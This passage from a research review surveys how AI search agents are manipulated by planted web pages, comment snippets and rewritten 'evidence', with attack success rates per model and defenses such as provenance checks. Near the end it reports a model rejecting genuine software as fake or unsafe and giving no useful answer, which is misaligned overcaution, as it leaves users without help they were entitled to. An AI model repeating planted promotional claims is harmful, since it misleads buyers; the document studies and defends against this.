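Hu proposes storing a claim's status in a separate field that travels with the claim, instead of in a sentence that the next model can rewrite, but did not build such a system. For an AI reader, the record could hold the claim, its root source and the number of observations found, which would be zero for Norvane's loop. Without such a record, an agent that saved "Norvane restores faster" in March and found the note in June might count its own note as a second source alongside the reference page.

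### When AI text becomes a source

Luo and colleagues warn that a published AI report can turn up in later searches and reinforce its own errors. Parts of this loop already exist. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract, a detector classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. In a trial on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text, the detector missed about 31%, so the true share may be higher.

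AI-generated text isn't necessarily wrong, and most of these pages were probably not chatbot answers. But 28 came from Factually, a website that describes itself as an AI-powered research tool, so in those cases one AI system was using another's research as a source.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI, is a larger example. Gizmodo reports that the Guardian found nine citations of Grokipedia in GPT-5.2's answers to more than a dozen questions, and that Gizmodo's own test produced such citations too. Grokipedia content has also appeared in Claude's answers, according to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*. Even human-edited sites can contain AI-written text. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that more than 5% of new Wikipedia articles contain passages that AI probably wrote, and warns that these passages can enter later models'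 training data.

The StateGlobe experiment is the documented case closest to a full circle of citations. A model invented statistics, ChatGPT cited the site that published them, and the numbers reached an academic paper. To close the circle, the site would have to cite one of those later works as evidence, and no published case appears to trace every step for a single claim. The case of the invented disease bixonimania doesn't either, because the journal paper that mentioned the disease cited the fake preprints, not a chatbot.

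A reader should treat an AI-written page in a citation graph like any other page, by following its sources and counting the observations they lead to. A page that names no sources makes the graph larger without adding to that count.

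## Which attacks succeed against AI search agents

Many of the experiments described so far gave a model a few pages and asked for a verdict. A search agent can run another search and find a page that contradicts the promoter's, or it may never find the promoter's pages. Tests of whole agents therefore give a better idea of how often misleading pages would affect the advice a buyer receives.

### Six attacks on thirteen models

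SearchGEO, by Chen and colleagues, is the broadest of these tests. It has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, including one about supplements for type 2 diabetes. For each question, the researchers invented a product or service and wrote pages promoting it. They saved the real Google results, then replaced either the first result or the first three with planted pages. The agent could search again, and queries far from the original question went to live Google, which had no planted pages.

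GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each answer recommended the invented product. Recommendations with a caveat, such as a suggestion to see a doctor first, still counted. GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the 13 backend models under test, but Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with its judgments on every case in a sample. In the 572 runs without planted pages, no model recommended an invented product.

| Attack | What the researchers planted | Average success, 13 models | Highest success, any model |
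|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Commands in parts of a page that people don't see | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden evidence | Claims in the same hidden parts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | A claim in the snippet of a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | One page from an invented institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Synthetic consensus | Three pages of different kinds that agree without citing one another | 24.8% | 72.7% |
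| Authority plus citation chain | An authoritative page, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The last three attacks resemble authority laundering, manufactured consensus and circular citation, although the chain of references ends at an invented authority instead of looping back to its start. SearchGEO has no separate attack for selective omission, unsupported precision or benchmark laundering, so it can't rank all six families. The authority attack also used one planted page while the other two used three, which may explain some of the difference between 14.2% and 37.2%.

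The citation chain succeeded in 65.7% of cases about consumer technology, compared with 42.0% in law, 23.1% in health and 18.2% in finance. Norvane would fall in or near consumer technology, the worst-affected category.

On the ten non-Google models, the chain did at least as well as the consensus attack. Chen and colleagues infer that most models look for an authoritative source before endorsing an unfamiliar name. A real product with customers, like Norvane, might need less support, but SearchGEO did not include one.

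### Differences between models

Success rates varied about as much between models as between attacks. Four developers had more than one model in the test, and in each case the lower-tier model was easier to mislead. The table gives the success rate against each model across all six attacks.

| Developer | Higher tier | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.0% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.5% |
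| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini: 0.8% | GPT-5.4-nano: 6.4% |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro: 9.1% | V4-Flash: 20.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 21.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 25.8%; Gemini 3 Flash: 31.4% |

A company that saves money on its backend model may therefore be giving people worse recommendations without telling them. But paying more doesn't guarantee better recommendations, since Google's higher-tier model did slightly worse than DeepSeek's lower-tier one and much worse than the other two. The remaining four models, from Moonshot, xAI, Alibaba and MiniMax, ranged from 7.2% to 17.4%.

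Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed nothing in 264 attempts, but its true endorsement rate could still be as high as about 1.1%. By a common rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials could have a probability of up to about 3 ÷ *n*. The limit should be somewhat higher here because the attempts reused 44 questions, so they were not fully independent.

The models that resisted the attacks seem to have done so for different reasons. Sonnet often pointed out that the planted pages looked coordinated and based its answer on the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched more than once in fewer than a fifth of cases, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on knowledge from its training. DeepSeek V4-Pro searched the most, about five times per question, but still endorsed an invented product in 9.1% of cases. The number of searches an agent runs is therefore a poor sign of how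 carefully it evaluates the results.

Prior knowledge should help less with new kinds of product, and a smaller SearchGEO experiment supports this. Chen and colleagues planted three pages promoting an invented "skill", an add-on that gives an AI agent new abilities. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases and the larger GPT-5.5 in 16 of 18. Sonnet never recommended it, but also rejected some genuine software. GPT-5.4-mini's rate in the main test was only 0.8%, which was a poor guide to its performance here.

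None of the experiments in this section included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which have since succeeded the models in SearchGEO. SearchGEO tested only one pair of models from successive generations of the same line, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The consensus attack's success rate fell from 72.7% on the older model to 45.5% on the newer one, but the citation chain's rose from 65.9% to 75.0%. A newer model may resist one attack better and another worse, so each attack needs to be tested again on it.

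### More sources, more copies and a higher rank

Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, the most easily misled model, to find out what made the planted pages effective. The pages in the consensus attack looked like an institution's brief, a forum discussion and a news article. One page succeeded 39% of the time, two pages 55% and three pages 77%. When they repeated a single institutional page two or three times, the success rate stayed about the same. Some isolated judges did respond to exact copies, so this result may be specific to the model or to the way it received its search results.

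The position of the three consensus pages in the search results made no significant difference. They succeeded 77.3% of the time at the top, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. Each figure is based on about 44 cases and has a margin of error of around 14 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But it does show that checking only the first few results is not enough.

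A warning in the agent's instructions helped, but unevenly. The warning ranked types of evidence, told the agent to treat web text as potentially hostile, and required two or three independent sources before the agent accepted a claim. The table gives attack success rates without and with the warning.

| Model | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Authority plus citation chain | All six attacks |
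|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% → 25.0% | 72.7% → 54.5% | 65.9% → 68.2% | 31.4% → 24.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 22.7% → 18.2% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 61.4% → 45.5% | 20.1% → 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 25.0% → 4.5% | 29.5% → 6.8% | 45.5% → 25.0% | 17.4% → 6.1% |

With the prompt in place, the citation chain was the strongest attack on all three models, probably because it appears to supply what the prompt requires. An agent that finds an institution, a review and a forum thread in agreement can mistake them for three independent sources, because the prompt doesn't help it discover that they are not.

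The software around a model can also change how well it resists attacks. Chen and colleagues ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with nearly standard settings. The success rate of forged authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1% against Gemini 3 Flash but fell from 22.7% to 11.4% against DeepSeek V4-Flash. The researchers did not work out which part of OpenClaw was responsible. A company would therefore need to test its own product rather than rely on a model's published rate.

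### Answers that shift without a recommendation

An attack can fail to win a recommendation and still affect the answer. To measure this, Chen and colleagues had a model score how far each answer had moved from a correct reference answer (0) toward the promoter's goal (1). A neutral mention of the product scores 0.25, and presenting it as one option among several scores 0.5. They then compared each model with itself:

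shift = score with planted pages − score without planted pages

A *silent shift* is a failed attack that still produced a shift of at least 0.3. There were 183 among the 2,973 failed attacks. Adding them to the 459 successful attacks raises the share of affected answers from 13.4% to 18.7%.

When the citation chain attack failed, it still caused a silent shift 15.0% of the time. The rate was 9.6% for forged authority, 8.8% for synthetic consensus, and between 2.5% and 2.7% for hidden text and misleading snippets. Hidden text and misleading snippets hardly ever worked, so their rates may mostly reflect variation in a model's answers between runs, and a similar share of the other silent shifts could be noise. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eight silent shifts.

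Finance had the fewest outright recommendations of any subject, about 5% of cases, but the most silent shifts, 75 of the 183. A model might decline to recommend an invented fund but still adopt the fund's optimistic view of likely returns. An audit that only searched answers for the product's name would miss such a shift.

An outside judge that saw only the question and the answer gave misled answers an average credibility of 0.39 out of 1 and the others 0.79. On consumer-technology questions, the models rated their own misled answers 0.61 on average, while the outside judge rated the same answers 0.30. An agent that reviews its own draft is therefore a weaker safeguard than a separate reviewer.

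### Thirteen words on a page of user posts

SearchGEO assumes that the promoter's pages have already reached the search results. The success of a real campaign also depends on how often agents retrieve those pages.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that research agents often return to the same few forum threads and videos when they investigate different questions on one subject. In one group of product comparisons, a single YouTube video turned up for 11 questions. Anyone can add a comment to many of these pages. The paper introduces WARP, which measures how often agents retrieve an altered page and how often it then affects their reports.

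The researchers put 176 questions on 11 subjects to three open-source research systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words naming an invented product or business to the snippet of one frequently retrieved page, without changing the real pages. In one example, the text added to a Reddit post's snippet praised a fictional Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the report called the restaurant highly recommended and cited Reddit.

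| System | Retrieved the altered page | Named the invented item, if retrieved | Named the invented item, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the altered page affected 38% to 51% of reports, and the survey by Luo and colleagues repeats that range. This range covers only runs that had retrieved the page. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the invented item.

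Getting an agent to name an item is easier than getting it to recommend one, so these figures are not directly comparable with SearchGEO's. Zhang and colleagues also chose each page because it turned up often for the same questions they later tested, so a promoter should expect lower retrieval rates on new questions. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a current model might detect that a recommendation appears in only one comment.

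More surrounding text reduced the effect but did not remove it. When the systems received whole Reddit threads with a passage of about 130 words at the end, they named the invented item in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved an altered page. The passage made up less than 4% of the text they read. The rate again varied by subject. An invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of the reports from runs that retrieved its page, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. Each of those percentages comes from a small number of runs.

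After an early draft became public, moderators of a Reddit community about supplements said people were already attempting this kind of manipulation there. Zhang and colleagues responded by running a second test of 460 questions adapted from posts about supplements, many of which lack regulatory approval. Co-STORM retrieved an altered snippet for 21.5% of the questions and named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. These questions were more varied than those in the first test, so 10% is probably closer to what one campaign could achieve across a broad subject.

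Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial products, because that would have meant publishing false content on the real web. Instead, they counted how often two such products cited sites built on user posts. These sites made up 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations (0.4%) and 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 (12.1%). Other things being equal, a promoter who posts on such sites is much more likely to reach Gemini's users than OpenAI's.

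Ignoring all user posts blocks the attack but also loses people's first-hand experience. When the researchers removed sites that host user posts, Co-STORM's average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though they doubt that the score captures what personal accounts contribute. Filters that look for unnatural text did not work, because the planted sentences read more smoothly than ordinary posts.

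### One false article among thousands

An agent may have plenty of accurate pages available and still give the wrong answer. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this with four invented worlds, with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They wrote questions about these worlds and removed any that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four tries, which left 587. Each agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds and had instructions to be skeptical and compare sources. In half the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search's results.

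| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly either way.

In one example, an invented law sets a maximum penalty of $2.5 million, and at least four accurate articles give that figure. A false article puts it at $8.7 million, cites an invented study and calls the lower figure a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and gave the same wrong answer.

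The agents did not search noticeably more when the evidence conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with the false article and 6.45 without it, and the models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell. People who used the same search tool on 50 of the questions answered 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it. That sample was small and came from one of the four worlds, but it shows that the evidence was sufficient to answer the questions.

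These results look much worse than SearchGEO's, partly because the tests measure different things. Shah and Ozgur counted every wrong answer as a failure, not only those that repeated the false article. They also removed questions that the model could answer from its own knowledge, and such knowledge may have protected GPT-5.4-mini in SearchGEO. An agent researching a newly released product would similarly have no prior knowledge of it to rely on. The newest model Shah and Ozgur tested was GPT-5, which is now several generations old.

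Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that agents trust the top result too much. They never placed the false article lower down, so their experiment can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content. SearchGEO found no significant effect of rank, and rank hardly mattered in the MisKnow-Agent experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The false article's direct rebuttal of the correct figure may have influenced Shah and Ozgur's agents more than its position did.

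### Invented topics on the live web

In live tests, content must first get into the search results, a step that most laboratory tests assume. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues posted about three topics on nine public sites that AI search already cited often. The topics were the fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a fictional ergonomic keyboard, and the opinion that AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Every day for a week, they asked ten AI search products five questions on each topic.

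| Topic | Products that cited the posts | Answers that cited them, after a product's first citation | Answers that repeated an invented detail, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Fictional keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages exclude products that never cited the posts and the days before each of the other products first cited one. Over the whole week, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited a post and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. If the answers were evenly divided among the topics, the citation rates were about 39% for the concept, 5% for the opinion and 9% for the keyboard.

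Anyone who asked about the concept could find only the planted posts. The opinion had already been discussed widely, and the keyboard questions were about what to buy, which many real pages cover. Liu and colleagues caution that they can't identify a single cause because the topics differed in several ways. The keyboard is the most relevant case for a seller like Norvane's maker. Even when the AI products cited the planted posts, they seldom repeated the invented claims.

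Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with ten more fictional topics, with three posts each. AI products cited the posts or repeated their details for nine of the ten. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated an invented detail. The three topics about consumer products had the lowest citation rates, at 22.9% for a toy, 22.4% for a smart-home device and zero for a storage box. The search products seem to have misread the storage box's name, so that result may not be typical of its category. DeepSeek cited none of the posts in either experiment.

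The site a post appeared on mattered more than the number of posts. For each of five little-known travel destinations, Liu and colleagues put one article on a site that AI search often cited and a matched article on a site that it rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first every time. On the other sites, the most successful attempt needed 20 posts to appear in answers, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week.

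Adding posts on an often-cited site brought more citations, with diminishing returns. Twenty posts received 128 citations, only about five times the 24 that one post received. Each number of posts was tested on a different fictional topic, so the topics themselves could explain some of the increase. Someone auditing an AI reader should look first at the sites that it cites most often and that let anyone post.

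Liu and colleagues deleted all the posts after 11 days, but Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, kept citing the ones about the concept for the remaining four days of the experiment. A publisher's correction may therefore take time to reach people who rely on AI search.

These experiments measured whether answers cited posts and repeated their details, not whether the answers recommended anything or whether anyone believed them. An answer that cited a post while doubting it would still count.

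*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes the best-known live test, in which the BBC reporter Thomas Germain got AI tools to present him as the world's best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. In February 2026 he published one article on his personal website with the results of an invented contest in South Dakota. He told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that the site gets little traffic. ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim within a day, but Claude did not.

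Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that nobody was searching for the subject, which made it easy to dominate. In that respect the contest resembled the Cactus Gravity Protocol rather than a crowded market such as backup software. A single test also can't show how reliably each assistant would behave. Claude may have rejected the article or never found it.

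People are already using the same technique for more than jokes. The BBC's follow-up investigation found people using it to play down the health risks of supplements and to influence what Google's AI tells people about retirement finances, according to a Bulgarian account in Dnes.bg, *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*.

Google has since changed its public position, so its rates from early 2026 may be out of date. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search. Google told the BBC that this only clarified existing practice, and the BBC found people still using the same tricks. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in late October Google's John Mueller advised against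 such tactics because the company's systems would eventually catch up, which implies that they had not yet done so.

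## Provenance checks and what they cost

Search engines will not filter out every misleading page, so an AI reader has to check what it finds before repeating it. The six attack families exploit missing checks. Those checks fit into one procedure, which starts from the agent's draft answer. Later steps depend on earlier ones, so an agent can't tell, for example, how many independent sources a claim has until it has traced each page to its origin.

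| Step | Families it mainly addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the draft into separate claims | All six, because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported claims | A claim that the draft only implies, such as that one event caused another, may not make the list |
| 2. Trace each claim to its root source | Circular citation, benchmark laundering, unsupported precision | Many pages name no source, and some sources sit behind paywalls |
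| 3. Record who made the claim and what they gain | Authority laundering, benchmark laundering | Secret payments and ghostwriting leave few signs |
| 4. Merge sources that share an origin | Manufactured consensus, circular citation | Paid reviewers who write their own words look independent |
| 5. Compare the claim's scope with the question, and list the missing comparisons | Selective omission, unsupported precision | Often only the publisher can supply what is missing |
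| 6. Search for contrary evidence | Selective omission, authority laundering | A new product may have no outside coverage, and a promoter may own the pages that turn up |
| 7. State what remains unverified | All six | A later summary may drop the caveat, or the person may skip it |

Tools exist for parts of this, such as root counting for step 2, copy detection for step 4, and Grounded Monitor for testing whether the evidence establishes a claim or only suggests it.

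### The procedure applied to Norvane

Suppose a hospital with 600 machines asks an AI agent which backup product restores data fastest. The agent drafts this answer: "Norvane restores data faster than its rival, taking 35 minutes against 60, according to several websites."

1. The sentence contains three claims: a test produced these times, Norvane is generally faster, and several websites found this separately.
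2. The websites are a newspaper item and a reference page. Both lead back to the maker's press release, and from there to the maker's website, which reports a test on six machines.
3. The maker ran the test and profits from the result.
4. The four pages count as one source.
5. The test covered six machines, and the hospital has 600. The maker does not give the rival's version or settings, the spread of the times, or the number of tests it ran.
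6. One search for the rival's own tests and another for independent tests find nothing.
7. The agent rewrites its answer: "Norvane's maker reports restoring six machines in 35 minutes, against 60 for its rival. I found no independent test, no result for a system of your size, and no statement of how many tests the maker ran."

After the checks, the evidence supports a 54% to 59% chance that Norvane is the better product, rather than the 75% that the published win suggests at face value. The maker's files support only 10%, but the checks can't get the agent to that figure because the three lost tests are not on the web. To check this one sentence, the agent opened four pages and ran two extra searches.

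### Why a true sentence passes a fact-check

A conventional fact-checker would pass Norvane's sentence because it is true and readers infer the doubtful claim themselves. An agent that checked only the sentence could add "verified" to its answer and strengthen the misleading impression.

GEO can also change how much influence a page has without changing its facts. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) study what they call malicious GEO, in which someone rewrites a page this way to suit a model's citation habits. A fact-checker finds nothing wrong with the rewritten page. Filtering by style also risks rejecting careful writing, which uses the same statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing that the rewriting adds.

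Li and colleagues' defense, GEO Defender, has two parts. The first adjusts the reranker, a small model that decides which search results reach the model writing the answer, to rank original pages above rewritten copies. The second gives the answering model written lessons about using sources, which another model compiles by comparing earlier successes and failures. They built both parts from 36 examples and tested them on 616 cases. Each case had one rewritten page among ten, and four of the seven rewriting methods had not appeared in the examples.

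With GEO Defender, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell from 50.3% to 6.2%, averaged over five models. A filter for unnatural text left it at 50.0%, and a fixed warning in the prompt lowered it only to 47.0%. The warning also reduced GPT-5.5's use of honest pages from 89.7% to 71.7% of the level in answers written without any rewritten page. With GEO Defender, this figure was 94.1% on average, higher than with no defense.

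The 50.3% counts every answer that used the rewritten page, whether or not the answer misled anyone. A relevant page therefore counts as a successful attack once it is rewritten, even if the model would have cited the original. GEO Defender also evaluates how a page looks rather than where its claims came from. An honest small company could lose its place for using an optimization tool, while Norvane's plain sentence might remain.

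### Fact-checking as security

Schlichtkrull argues in *Attacks by Content* (2025) that fact-checking should be part of an agent's security, because filters for hidden commands cannot catch misleading information. The proposed pipeline has five steps:

1. Choose which claims are worth checking, according to the stakes and how doubtful they are.
2. Search for outside evidence, including fact-checks that others have already published.
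3. Assess how reliable each source is.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim.
5. Explain the decision to the user.

The third step, source criticism, has traditionally not been part of automated fact-checking. Provenance enters the pipeline at this step, but there is no separate step for merging copies or checking which results are missing.

To test the idea, Schlichtkrull gave 19 models documents that a research agent had supposedly found and asked whether to include each one in a summary for the user. All 60 documents were misleading, with ten each on finance, health, law, politics, charity and useless products. Some runs also included a sentence refuting the document, a critical background note on its source, or both. The averages below weight the 19 models equally.

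| What the model received | Average share passed on to the user | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The document alone | 88% | 62% to 98% |
| The document and a refutation | 39% | 3% to 77% |
| The document and a warning about its source | 15% | 0% to 50% |
| The document and both | 5% | 0% to 32% |

The source warning worked better than the refutation on all 19 models. This supports step 3 of the procedure, but the experiment did not match the two texts for strength, so the warnings may have been more damning.

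The experiment shows that models use a good check when given one, but not that they can produce one themselves. Schlichtkrull wrote both texts in advance, already knowing the right answer, and notes that the best fact-checking systems judge only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly. Promoters can also plant evidence where a checker will look for it. The test contained no honest documents, so a model that excluded everything would have had a perfect score.

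Charity appeals were the hardest category. Models relayed more than 99% of them when they had only the document. Donations peak just after a disaster, when people expect a quick answer and little reliable evidence is online. A product launch gives a seller like Norvane's maker a similar opportunity, before anyone else has tested the product.

### Evidence rewritten until it looks like news

Searching for evidence helps less if someone has written the evidence to survive inspection. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, built a test called MisBelief from such material. GPT-4.1 read a real news article and wrote a false claim based on it. It then played three roles: a Planner that drafted three social media comments implying the claim was true, a Reviewer that assessed how authentic each one seemed, and a Refiner that rewrote them to answer the Reviewer's objections. The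 Reviewer and Refiner repeated their steps for up to five rounds.

One false claim was that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones across Latin America. The first draft was a comment from someone surprised to hear it, and the Reviewer objected that it had no source. By the third round it had become a report that Chile's national broadcaster had interviewed local astronomers about brief disruptions. Refinement added the outward signs of provenance. Over three rounds, the share of drafts that mentioned a date or time rose from 4% to 44%, and the share that named one of five well-known news outlets rose from 1% to 27%.

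The 4,800 claims covered eight subjects and three levels of difficulty. Seven models rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, counting Qwen-turbo with and without reasoning as two models. On the hardest claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 with no evidence, 1.72 with the first drafts of the evidence, and 3.91 after three rounds of polishing. Across the models, belief rose by an average of 93%. Qwen-turbo ended at 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without, perhaps because a model that reasons more builds a more coherent case from false premises.

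The evidence also changed GPT-5's advice, though less often than its verdicts. Wan and colleagues wrote 800 practical questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, for cases where the evidence had already reversed GPT-5's verdict. Its advice changed in 29% of them.

These scores probably overstate the danger to a search agent. The models were prompted to judge each claim "based on the provided evidence" and could not look anything up. A search agent could look for the Chilean broadcast, fail to find it, and doubt the claim. Step 2 is for this kind of check, and it works best when the invented evidence names something specific enough to search for.

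Wan and colleagues propose a different defense, Deceptive Intent Shielding. An analyst model reads the claim and the evidence, describes what the evidence is meant to make people believe, and places a warning in front of it. They reason that fabricated evidence may be hard to disprove even when its purpose is obvious. With GPT-4.1 as the analyst, GPT-5's average belief in the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. With GPT-5 as its own analyst, it fell only to 3.37. GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, which may have helped it recognize the pattern.

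The weak point is the criterion for deceptive intent. The analyst's instructions call for a warning whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true, which honest evidence also does. Wan and colleagues report that GPT-5 recognized about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim, but that figure doesn't measure whether the model can tell deceptive evidence from honest evidence. All the claims in the test were false, so the false-alarm rate on honest text is unknown. Like Grounded Monitor, the analyst would probably give Norvane and an honest maker the same warning.

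### Who may make a claim about whom

Another approach doesn't require judging truth or intent. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies agents that choose between software packages in a registry, a public catalogue of reusable code. The registry controls some fields of each entry, such as the date of the last update, and the publisher writes a free-text description.

In one example, the description of a package called poolwarden presents it as the successor to a competitor, connreef, and claims that work on connreef has stopped. This is false, and the registry's own fields show that connreef was updated 14 months more recently and has 69 times as many weekly downloads, but the agent still installs poolwarden.

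No registry records whether a team plans to keep working on its software, so an automated check can't easily establish that the sentence is false. But the registry does show that poolwarden's publisher does not own connreef. Louck and colleagues call the missing condition *standing*. Publishers have standing to make claims about their own products, and about other products only on matters where the platform has given them authority. In their system, a language model identifies each claim in a description and its subject, and a fixed rule determines whether the publisher has standing. If not, the system deletes the sentence and the agent chooses again.

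On two models, the false sentences changed 131 of 144 decisions. The check stopped 130 of those and altered none of 348 choices between ordinary packages. It flagged 0.9% of 645 honest comparisons and added one model call, which raised the cost of a decision by about 13%. On 13 other models, the attack succeeded in 51% of decisions, and 10% of those successes remained after the sentence was deleted. Some of these reflect the models' own preferences, because 7% still chose the attacker's package after the researchers removed the whole description.

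Attribution alone gave little protection, as with the label "requester-reported" in Hu's experiments. When the system rewrote each description as a statement by its publisher, the false claim still succeeded in 72 of 72 cases. The model repeated the attribution, then reasoned as though the claim were established. Adding a warning that nobody had checked the descriptions reduced this to 51 of 72.

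A strict version of the rule would remove the sentence "Norvane took 35 minutes and its rival took 60" because it includes a claim about a competitor. It would also remove every fair comparison that a vendor publishes. Norvane's maker could still write "Norvane restores six machines in 35 minutes", which is about its own product, and leave out the tests Norvane lost. Checking standing protects a product from its competitors' claims but does nothing about a publisher's selective claims for its own product.

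Provenance checks can also block useful claims. Under the basic rule, a developer has no authority to warn that someone else's package has a security hole. Louck and colleagues suggest that platforms give recognized security teams that authority, but someone would have to decide which teams to recognize.

### What a signature establishes

The open web has no registry that ties each page to a publisher. Digital signatures could solve part of this problem. A publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from a text, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the text came from the key's holder and has not changed since. A publisher credential connects the key to a named organization.

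This would help with step 3 by exposing a site that copies a newspaper's design, because the site could not produce the newspaper's signature. It would help less with press releases that the newspaper hosts for a fee. If the newspaper signed everything with one key, a paid release would carry the same signature as an investigation. Separate keys for edited and paid material would let an AI reader tell them apart.

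A signature on Norvane's sentence would prove that the maker published it, which nobody doubts. The maker would sign it whether or not Norvane was the faster product, so the signature is no evidence either way about which product is faster.

Models may treat a valid signature as evidence that a claim is true. When Louck and colleagues attached a valid signature to the attacker's package, the false claim succeeded in 69 of 72 cases, compared with 72 of 72 without it. In 36 of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim about the competitor, although the signature had no bearing on that claim.

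It would be more informative for a maker to publish a signed and dated announcement before each test, because a reader could then notice if the results never appeared. The maker could still test in private, but an AI reader could decide to count only announced tests.

### Time, money and honest publishers

Six extra tool calls for one sentence become 60 for an answer with ten such sentences, and the person has to wait for them. Schlichtkrull's first step, choosing what to check, is therefore unavoidable. A check is worth running if

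chance that it changes the answer × harm from the wrong answer > cost of the check

A hospital's choice of backup system easily passes this test, while a question about who won a hot-dog contest usually doesn't. The test is difficult to apply because an agent has to estimate the first two quantities before it has checked anything.

Chen and colleagues point out that the work is also uneven, since a promoter writes a few coordinated pages once, whereas the AI reader has to check their origin and independence for each query. Reusing results would reduce this repeated work. Schlichtkrull notes that misleading claims often recur, which makes stored fact-checks very effective, though they would not yet cover a product launched last week.

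False alarms are a separate drawback, and they matter more when most pages are honest. Suppose that 5% of 2,000 pages mislead, and that a check catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 misleading pages and 95 honest ones, so more than half of the pages it penalized would be honest. With a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, as in Louck and colleagues' test, it would flag about 17 honest pages, or 16% of the pages it flagged.

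The penalty can be severe and somewhat arbitrary. When Louck and colleagues' system deleted a sentence, the publisher kept on average only 28% to 42% of its description, because many descriptions are short. They also ran the check on 600 ordinary pairs of entries with two models. One flagged six and the other four, with only two in common. The rates were similar, but which honest publisher lost a sentence depended largely on the model.

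Provenance checks are more likely to exclude small publishers than large ones, because a new company with one honest test often has no outside reviews. Requiring two or three independent sources would exclude it along with Norvane, and the established rival would win by default. Schlichtkrull raises a related worry about bias in the data behind fact-checking systems. One study found that journalists rated claims from male sources as more credible than claims from female sources, and an agent that learned from such judgments could systematically exclude marginalized people.

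Qualifying a page's claims harms an honest publisher much less than excluding the page. If an answer reports a small company's own test and calls it unconfirmed, buyers still learn about the company and can ask for its other results, which gives the company a reason to publish them.

### A model that rejected the real thing

Chen and colleagues measured over-rejection in their side test on agent skills. Ten questions asked for a skill that would let OpenClaw handle a high-stakes task such as booking travel. The model saw ordinary search results in the clean version, while in the attacked version three planted pages of different kinds recommended an invented skill.

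| Version and outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Clean: gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Attacked: recommended the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

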